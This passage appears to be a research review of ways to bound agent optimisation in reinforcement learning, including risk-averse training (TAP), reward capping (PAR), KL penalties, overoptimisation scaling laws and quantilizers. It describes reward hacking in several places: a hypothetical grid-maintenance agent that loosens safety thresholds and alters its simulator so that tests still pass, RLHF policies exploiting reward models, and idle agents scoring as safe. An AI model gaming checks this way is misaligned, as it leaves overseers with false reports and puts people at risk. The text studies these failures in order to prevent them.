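When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, the first and last terms are zero. The agent can then learn only from differences in progress, so a progress reward helps if some failed attempts get further than others.

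In theorem proving, a proof checker can count how many goals remain, so training can reward progress. With a progress reward, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 for outcome reward alone. A 30-billion-parameter model took 5.4 rounds instead of 8.5, and three of the five outcome-only runs broke down before finishing. A gentler training algorithm prevented the breakdowns but took 19.2 rounds.

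The progress reward had no effect in software repair. Li and Shi measured progress as the share of hidden tests that a repair passed, and none of 156 attempts passed any. A developer can check for this problem before training by running the starting model a few times and seeing whether its failed attempts get different progress scores.

In another task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The agent never read the access file on its own, so rewards could not reinforce that step, and every method that relied only on rewards failed. A single demonstration was enough to teach the agent to do it.

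### When the harmful action is usually harmless

Rules like Li and Shi's work if a program can recognise a bad action when the agent takes it. But often the same action is safe on most days and disastrous on a few. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to delete three old price tables from a company's database. This is usually safe, but in 10% of episodes a nightly job still uses the tables, and they hold 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The agent can check first, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

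Suppose a successful deletion earns 1, a harmful one earns −0.5, and checking first always earns 0.7. With a 10% chance of harm, deleting directly earns 0.85 on average, so an agent that maximises the average never checks. A cautious user might still prefer the certain 0.7. Dong and colleagues represent this preference with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that the user would value as much as the gamble:

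(1/β) × log(average of e^(βr)),

where r is the reward and β is a negative number that sets how much the user dislikes risk. They use β = −2, at which deleting directly is worth only about 0.47 and checking is clearly better.

Tail-aware post-training (TAP) changes only how GRPO turns rewards into scores. It standardises the rewards, as GRPO does, then gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially as its reward falls. The weights average 1 across the group, and each attempt's score is 1 minus its weight. The table shows the scores for a group of ten attempts with the rewards above.

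| Attempts | GRPO | GRPO, penalty × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 delete directly without harm | +0.54 each | +0.40 each | +0.99 each |
| 3 check first | −0.14 each | +0.20 each | +0.96 each |
| 1 deletes directly and causes harm | −2.86 | −2.99 | −8.81 |
| Total for deleting directly | +0.41 | −0.59 | −2.87 |

Under GRPO, the six lucky deletions outweigh the disaster, and training pushes the agent towards deleting directly. Under TAP the disaster dominates.

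The middle column shows why a larger penalty helps so little. GRPO divides every score by the spread of the rewards in the group, and a larger penalty increases that spread almost as much as it increases the loss. In a group of ten, a single harmful attempt can't score below −3, however large the penalty. The eightfold penalty does shift this group towards checking, but the total for deleting directly can't fall below −1.

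A larger penalty also has no effect on groups in which nothing goes wrong. In a group of seven deletions that happen to cause no harm and three checks, the rewards differ only by the small amount deducted for checking, and standardisation magnifies this difference until each check scores −1.53. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards in their own benchmark by 8, the agents still caused harm in 94–96% of the episodes that contained a hazard.

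TAP has the same problem. In the harmless group, its formula gives each check −2.24, which is worse than under GRPO, so it needs groups large enough to include the occasional disaster. Dong and colleagues used 32 attempts per group. At a hazard rate of 10%, about 3% of such groups would contain no hazard, compared with 43% of groups of eight.

### What TAP achieved

Dong and colleagues' clearest result came from CAPE-Bench, where a hidden fact determines whether the action a user requests breaks a rule. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Harm is the share of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm, and completion is the share of safe episodes in which it reached the goal.

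| Qwen3-8B on CAPE-Bench | Harm | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| GRPO | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Constrained GRPO | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| TAP | 0.0% | 94.9% |

Constrained GRPO adds a penalty that keeps growing while the agent causes too much harm, but here it did no better than plain GRPO. The model trained with TAP learned to ask for permission in almost every episode, which took one extra call.

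The other results are weaker. SafeTask is Dong and colleagues' own benchmark of 1,295 tasks like the deletion of the price tables.

| Benchmark and model | Harm before training | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% | 84.6% | 74.6% |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 25.4% | 98.7% | 96.1% |
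| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% | 99.5% | 94.8% |

TAP reduced harm in every case, but OLMo-3-7B was only slightly safer with TAP than without training. Even Qwen3-8B caused harm in two thirds of the hazardous SafeTask episodes. If somebody made the same request 16 times, with hazards at their usual rate, the chance of at least one harmful result was about 60%.

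The perfect score on CAPE-Bench comes from 32 pairs of test tasks based on four templates, and nearly all the results come from single training runs. Dong and colleagues also set the penalty for checking so that the shortcut would earn more reward on average. The experiments therefore show what GRPO does when caution lowers average reward, but not how often this is the case in real training data.

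*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) provides some evidence of the same pattern in an agent that handles requests for repeat prescriptions. The agent asked an average of 2.8 questions per case after supervised training, but only 1.3 after GRPO. Its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

Shen's penalty for exceeding a request limit worked under ordinary GRPO because the agent lost a point for every violation, so the same behaviour scored best on both the average and the cautious measure. The two measures favour different behaviour only when a bad action usually goes unpunished. A developer who can guard against a rare harm with a rule that a program checks every time, such as "look for dependent jobs before deleting a table", may not need TAP.

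Risk aversion can also lower average returns. In a toy experiment with US investment returns since 1927, GRPO learned to choose shares, which returned 12.2% a year on average, while TAP chose short-term government debt, which returned 3.3%. A user who makes thousands of small, reversible requests may well prefer the higher average.

### Caution or paralysis

An agent penalised for side effects will still act if it has a safe way to earn reward and finds it during training. AUP's agents in SafeLife could build their patterns without touching the green ones, and gradually increasing the penalty's weight gave them time to learn how. Li and Shi's theorem prover could earn no reward by proving theorems, so it had nothing to gain by risking an error.

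To make sure that a safe option existed, Dong and colleagues kept a task in SafeTask only if its best safe route earned a positive reward in every outcome. On CAPE-Bench, they used only templates in which the untrained model already took the careful route at least 5% of the time, and they deducted 0.3 points for doing nothing. TAP's high completion rates depend partly on these choices. In a task where every useful action carries some risk of disaster, the same formula could make inaction the best policy.

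An agent that does nothing can also look safe in an evaluation. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, warns against giving safety credit to agents that merely fail to act at risky moments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an agent's performance detrimental if the result is worse than if nobody had deployed it, so an idle agent's performance would usually not count as detrimental.

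*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) treats "the task was done" and "nothing unauthorized was changed" as separate claims to measure. Ideally, an evaluation would measure both in the same episodes. Dong and colleagues report completion only for safe episodes and harm only for hazardous ones, so their main results don't show how often an agent that discovers a hazard finishes the job safely and how often it stops.

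## Does capping the reward or limiting optimisation improve training?

An impact penalty requires some measure of everything an agent changes. A designer can avoid needing that measure by limiting how much reward the agent can earn, or how far training moves the policy from one people already trust. Developers routinely use both kinds of bound, mostly to keep training from breaking down.

### Clipped scores in Atari games

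In 2015 DeepMind's DQN agent learned to play 49 Atari video games with the same training settings. Scores differ widely between games, and settings that suit rewards of 1 can make training unstable when rewards are in the thousands. DeepMind therefore clipped the rewards, counting every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1.

Clipping hid the size of each reward from the agent. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1. The agent has no reason to chase a ghost if it can eat two pellets in the same time. In 2016 DeepMind researchers replaced clipping with a method that rescales rewards to suit each game. Overall performance didn't suffer, and some agents played quite differently.

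Clipping limits the reward at each step but not the total, since an agent can keep collecting +1s for as long as the game lasts. It made learning more stable but ruled out the best strategy in some games. It offers little protection against reward hacking, because an agent that finds a repeatable trick can still collect more reward by repeating it.

### A reward that levels off

Reward caps have a different purpose in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its score is the reward. Very high scores are suspect because they often come from answers unlike any that people compared.

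Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)),

where r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref its score for an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer. Improving from 0 to 2 points above the reference raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.88. Improving from 4 to 6 points raises it by less than 0.02, so the agent gains little by pursuing extreme scores.

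Fu and colleagues compared several ways of modifying the reward when training Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO. PPO is a policy gradient method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict returns. Another language model judged the answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won against the same model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

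| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the unmodified score, the reward model's ratings kept rising while the answers became almost worthless. Clipping the score also failed, probably because the ceiling rises with the running average during training. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking.

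The table shows each model at the end of training, which makes PAR look better than a comparison of each run's best checkpoint would. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on peak performance, measured by that best checkpoint. Its main benefit is keeping the model near its peak for longer. This makes early stopping easier, which means ending training before quality declines or going back to a checkpoint from before the decline. Developers normally need repeated outside evaluations to decide when to stop, but with PAR they can use the levelling-off of the reward itself as a signal.

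The benefit also depends on the model and the algorithm. Ordinary PPO training collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but not for Qwen3-4B-Base, where PAR made less difference. PAR also helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because large rewards mainly disrupt the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's standardisation also magnifies the small differences that PAR leaves between high-scoring answers.

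PAR never reverses the ranking of two answers, so the answer that best exploits the reward model still gets the highest reward. PAR discourages the policy from risking a low reward for a chance at such an answer, much as TAP's risk aversion does, but a hack that works reliably still gets a high reward.

### When enough is enough

Even if the reward stops increasing at a hundred paper clips, an agent that maximises expected reward may make spare clips in case it has miscounted, and guard them against theft. If these precautions raise its chance of having a hundred clips from 99% to 99.9%, they raise its expected reward.

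A satisficer that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success doesn't need such precautions. But extreme plans also pass the test, and the rule doesn't favour mild ones. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the best-known version of this objection, which is that a satisficer might build a maximiser because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. The risk depends on the threshold and on how the agent searches. If the agent considers ordinary plans first and the threshold is low, it will probably stop at an ordinary plan. A demanding threshold may leave only strange plans to choose from.

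*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* calls for much more research on agents that don't maximise any objective function. Another alternative is a homeostatic objective, which rewards keeping a quantity near a target level, as the body does with its temperature, so too much is as bad as too little. *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential* argues for giving agents several objectives, so that pouring resources into one becomes wasteful.

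*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would respect such targets. At each of 100 steps, a model chose how much to consume, and random fluctuations moved the level up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but when the level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points per step for every unit of deviation. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini largely succeeded with one target.

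With two independent targets, both models sometimes did well for a while and then drove one level far past its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini ended nearly 11,000 units above a target of 100. Near the end, it gained 320 points in a step by consuming 320 units, but lost over 100,000 points for the excess.

In another test, two resources had diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten of its units into the first resource at every step from the eleventh onwards. By the end, putting them into the second would have earned nearly seven times as much.

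These failures lowered the models' reward, so they weren't reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions or reverting to a tendency to maximise. Both models were small and are now old, and the experiments gave them objectives in a prompt without training them on the rewards. The results therefore show that stating a bound may not be enough to make a model stay within it, but not whether training on homeostatic rewards would be more stable or produce less capable agents.

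### The price of leaving the reference policy

Limits on optimisation usually rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, it is

D(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The divergence is zero if the policies are identical. If the reference flatters the user in 1% of its answers and the new policy does so in 50%, with no other change, the divergence is about 1.6. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective as

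average reward − β × D(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, which Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, use as their starting point. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

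Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference policy is correct 1% of the time. The best policy is correct 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2, and almost always at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. If the only answer that earned reward were instead a hack that the reference policy would produce once in a billion attempts, the best policy at β = 0.04 would still use it about 99% of the time. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the exact figures, but a β that allows a large gain in skill can also allow a large increase in hacking.

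*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how much the probability of a hack can change. But the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it penalises a better answer as much as an equally unlikely hack.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies.

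The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A less accurate proxy has a larger b, so its peak comes earlier and is lower.

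They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. For this method, the curve was R(d) = d × (a − bd), with different values of a and b. They fitted this formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model.

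In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as early stopping, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. The two findings are compatible because, if training would otherwise continue past the peak score, a penalty that keeps the policy closer to the peak improves the final model without raising the peak itself.

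Increasing a penalty does not always reduce reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first. The researchers tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the model showed similar reward hacking at all four when evaluated by a stronger judge.

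A better proxy permits more optimisation, but the gains come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the achievable improvement grows roughly like

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. The logarithm arises because the comparisons help the policy choose among the answers they cover, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the useful divergence and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. In experiments with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation.

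Developers can also penalise habits that a reward model wrongly favours. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the policy's answers during training and write new penalties for such habits. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests. The new penalties let training continue for longer and produced better final models. This bound improved performance only because the language model could recognise the bad habits.

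### When a small divergence hides a large hack

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose the reference policy scores above x with probability 1/x², so it scores above a million once in a trillion answers. Now suppose a new policy produces such an answer once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average score is at least 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.00015. The other 99,999 answers are no better than before. If the reference scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 50, so the KL penalty would meaningfully constrain the policy.

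A satisficer has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues model one as an agent that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the acceptable answers falls back to that of the reference as the threshold rises, because errors account for nearly all of the very high scores.

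Kwa and colleagues themselves give several good replies to this criticism. Scores from the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score, but using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13. The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty can keep improving the true result, though Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice.

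Bounding the reward for each answer, as PAR does, removes the problem because no single answer can then have an enormous score. But the bound has to apply to individual answers. If a designer instead applies a levelling-off function to the average reward, the policy soon has little more reward to gain and does best by reducing its divergence from the reference policy, which it can do by hacking rarely but severely and otherwise matching that policy.

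### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

A reward of 0 or 1 can't be heavy-tailed, which is one reason a KL penalty matters less when a program checks the answers. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for long reasoning, leaves the penalty out because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length. *MiMo* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) also remove it and report no loss of stability. Because Olmo 3 was trained without the penalty, the penalty can't explain why its models gave fewer instrumental answers as outcome training went on.

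*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) treats a penalty weight of zero as an ordinary choice, but practice varies. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

A weak penalty often reduces performance only slightly. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% accuracy with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found no noticeable difference in training on long interactions. A strong penalty reduces performance more. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.001 preserved the model's ability, but a weight of 0.1 lowered its average score by more than five percentage points compared with GRPO.

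A penalty meant to stop a model producing nonsense can be too strong even at a weight of 0.001. When *Kevin* (2025) added one while training a model to write programs for graphics processors, the reward levelled off. Strictly limiting the size of each update to the network worked better.

Other experiments found that the penalty did make training more stable. *APO* (2025) reports that, without the penalty, a model for images and text learned reasoning tasks faster but less steadily, and did worse on general tests. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes small models, trained from scratch, that received a reward only at the end of each task. Their errors increased during training when GRPO had no KL penalty. This penalty limited the distance from the policy that had just generated the data, not from a fixed reference.

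A fixed reference becomes more restrictive as a model improves. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends a penalty for long training runs but also periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the policy, because the penalty may otherwise dominate training. In theory, k rounds with weight β, resetting the reference between rounds, lead to the same optimal policy as one round with weight β/k, because each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β). In experiments with a learned reward model, however, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference led to significantly higher true reward. The result evidently depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimal policy.

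Without the KL penalty, GRPO still limits training by clipping its updates. If a token in a good answer has already become, for example, 20% more likely than when the model generated it, GRPO stops increasing its probability until it has fresh data. Large training systems often learn from answers written by an older version of the model, which makes large changes riskier. Sakhi and colleagues show that some successful methods for such data have a more cautious target policy than their formulas suggest. Where the standard formula would multiply an answer's probability by 148, one cautious version multiplies it by about 3.7. In their experiments, a method designed to be cautious in this way was more stable with old data. But like the changing reference in iterative GRPO, these limits don't cap the policy's total drift.

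### Choosing at random from the best tenth

A quantilizer limits the probability of every action directly. It ranks the actions of a reference policy by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it as a safer form of satisficing.

Suppose the reference policy imitates people, and one in 10,000 of its plans is a disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes any plan at most ten times more likely, so the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 1,000, even if a faulty reward function gives the disaster the highest reward. The expected harm is also at most ten times that of the reference policy. A KL limit guarantees much less. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is log 10, or about 2.3, but another policy with the same divergence could choose the disaster 32%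 of the time.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, using three simple environments with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than ordinary agents in all three environments. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two environments they did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

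*Explained simply quantilizers* describes a way to approximate a quantilizer by drawing n plans from the reference policy and taking the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, so Gao and colleagues' curves apply to it too. The limit on disasters holds for any n, but ordinary quality can still fall if n is too large given the reward model's accuracy. Sampling many plans for every decision also takes a lot of computation, and a contributor to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter says how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

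Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, compared with under 10% for the reference. The guarantee weakens further if the steps of a plan depend on one another. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times more likely than the reference would. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, but then has to generate and evaluate them.

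A quantilizer's limit on rare disasters also limits rare successes. If one reference plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds it at most once in 100,000 attempts. To find it reliably, the designer would have to reduce q to about one in a million, but the guarantee would no longer protect against a disaster that one reference plan in 10,000 would cause.

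## What can a bounded agent achieve when nobody can state the right bounds?

A designer has to choose a quantilizer's fraction q, the weight of an impact penalty or the length of a horizon, usually without knowing the right value. porby concedes that correct wide bounds would allow more capability than narrow ones, but that is little help to a designer who doesn't know the correct bounds. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its goal safe, and what a less capable agent could achieve with less information.

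### Why incompetence is usually harmless

In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome is everything that happens after the agent starts work, and the designer's true reward gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer can't write this reward down, so the agent gets a proxy. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist, in contrast to deontological ones, which judge actions directly, as imitation training does.

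Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the best that a policy can do with no information about the world or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second is the performance of a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into a number. This robot can rearrange the world into whatever scores highest, and hardly any such arrangement would be good for people. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

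The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it does nothing, people go on running the grid as before. Random actions also do little damage, because getting a software change accepted takes some competence. Suppose the company rewards a very capable agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes reduce recorded outages but raise the risk of a huge blackout.

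Random behaviour can be harmful, for example when driving a car. Marklund and colleagues' follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore replaces the first baseline with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. It also introduces degrees of catastrophe. In a toy world of 48 × 48 squares, the future without an agent is worth about 7.8 points. About 4.1 of these come from the good position people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they will still make. A future unrelated to anyone's preferences is worth 0, so an agent that lowers the total to 3.9 has removed half the value people would have had without it.

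### How much a designer would have to say

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives a lower limit on the information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a very capable agent is to stay above the threshold. In bits, it is at least

(1 / attainability) × D(threshold ‖ value of an arbitrary goal).

Attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability equal to the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. (Strictly, the second number is the average value plus half its standard deviation.)

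Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary goal is worth 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. Then D is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits,

and the designer must convey at least 2.33 million bits.

A simplified version of the toy problem shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only one in a hundred is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will find out which group that is, but the designer has to write the proxy beforehand. The agent then picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the designer must supply about 2.33 bits of information about the group. Since any of the million groups might be the attainable one, the designer has to do this for all of them, which takes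 about 2.33 million bits.

Random behaviour can still be safe in this toy world. Marklund and colleagues assume that picking a policy at random is more likely to give a safe outcome than picking an outcome at random. This assumption corresponds to the example of the robot on the floor.

Attainability affects the result far more than the value of the arbitrary goal does. If that value fell from 0.01 to one in a million, D would rise only from 2.33 to about 9 bits. If attainability fell from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would rise a thousandfold.

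A designer may be able to supply 2.33 million bits, which is about 290 kilobytes, or the text of a short novel. But a person's choice between two outcomes reveals at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million such choices, nearly eight times as many as in the largest experiments of Aouad and colleagues.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. For the coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of entries. The terabyte figure is the weaker part of this estimate, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are and not on how long it takes to describe one. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if the arbitrary goal were worth about 1 part in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Safe outcomes might conceivably be that rare, but the length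 of the agent's logs isn't evidence that they are, since most of the details in the logs don't affect the grid's safety.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the rewards for different outcomes are independent. Someone could then learn that people like a certain city and still have no evidence about whether they would like the same city with one more lamp post. Real preferences aren't like this, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version that allows some generalisation. They group outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and the rewards for different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the probability that the agent can reach some outcome in the cell.

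They argue that this is unlikely to help much. They assume that the world is deterministic and that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome.

The lower limit depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that a cell contains ten million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one of them with a probability of 99.995%, and the lower limit drops from 2.33 million bits to about 2.33. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because whatever rules out one version of a well-run grid will rule out many similar versions, but hardly all of them. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

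Because the formula uses the most attainable cell, one dependable fallback is enough to make the limit small. If the grid agent can always leave things as it found them, and all the futures in which it does so are about equally acceptable, the cell containing those futures has an attainability close to 1. The theorem then no longer rules out a safe proxy that is easy to specify, such as one that ranks the fallback above everything the designer hasn't examined. But an agent with that proxy might not achieve much.

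The best reason to doubt the theorem's pessimistic conclusion is that language models already generalise human preferences from limited data. A model is trained on trillions of tokens before people compare its answers, and much of that text is about what people want, fear and regret. This information counts towards the total, whoever supplied it. At most a few hundred thousand comparisons are then enough for a reward model to score most ordinary answers sensibly. The same text also shows which outcomes are realistic, whereas the theorem assumes that the proxy contains no information about the world beyond what the designer's preferences reveal. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree considerably about the risk, citing Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* as an example.

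A model may generalise well to ordinary cases but badly to extraordinary ones, which weakens this reply. Fu and colleagues' chatbot, for example, improved when they limited the reward but collapsed without the limit. The agent in the theorem searches every possible outcome for the one with the highest proxy reward, so it is especially likely to find the proxy's worst errors. The reply is therefore convincing for agents that stay near familiar behaviour, but much less so for a superintelligent one. Nobody knows whether reward models will improve faster than agents' ability to exploit them.

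The theorem also assumes that the agent understands its world perfectly and finds the best policy. It doesn't establish how capable a real agent must be before the result becomes relevant. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the network, so a deployed model isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model might still behave as if it were.

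### Some optimisation is better than none

If the designer can't supply enough information to make a very capable agent safe, a less capable agent may still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove a result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the baseline policy),

where the baseline policy picks at random among the best uninformed policies. A small λ keeps the agent close to this harmless behaviour, just as a large β does in an ordinary KL penalty. The theorem is that for any information budget, however small, there is a proxy within that budget and a positive λ with which the agent does better than the baseline. The only condition is that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ.

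Marklund and colleagues start the proof at λ = 0 and calculate the effect of the first small amount of optimisation. The true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true reward across the baseline policies, so it rises if policies with a higher proxy reward tend to be better. They choose a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise. By making η small enough, they can make the information the proxy contains about the true reward as small as they like. The noise is unrelated to the true reward, so the covariance is, on average, η times the variance of the policies' true values.

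For example, suppose two policies look equally good, but their true values are 0.6 and 0.8. The baseline chooses between them at random and averages 0.7, with a variance of 0.01. With η = 0.1, the average true value at first rises by only 0.001 for each unit of λ.

The theorem shows that a good level of optimisation exists, but not how to find it. It also relies on a convenient proxy whose errors are pure noise, whereas real proxies have systematic errors. If the maintenance policies with the fewest recorded outages tend to be those with the loosest safety thresholds, the covariance is negative and even a little optimisation makes the grid less safe. A designer could check for this by having engineers rate a sample of ordinary policies, but that would show only whether to begin optimising, not when to stop. To locate the peak, Gao and colleagues needed a second reward model that they could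 treat as the truth.

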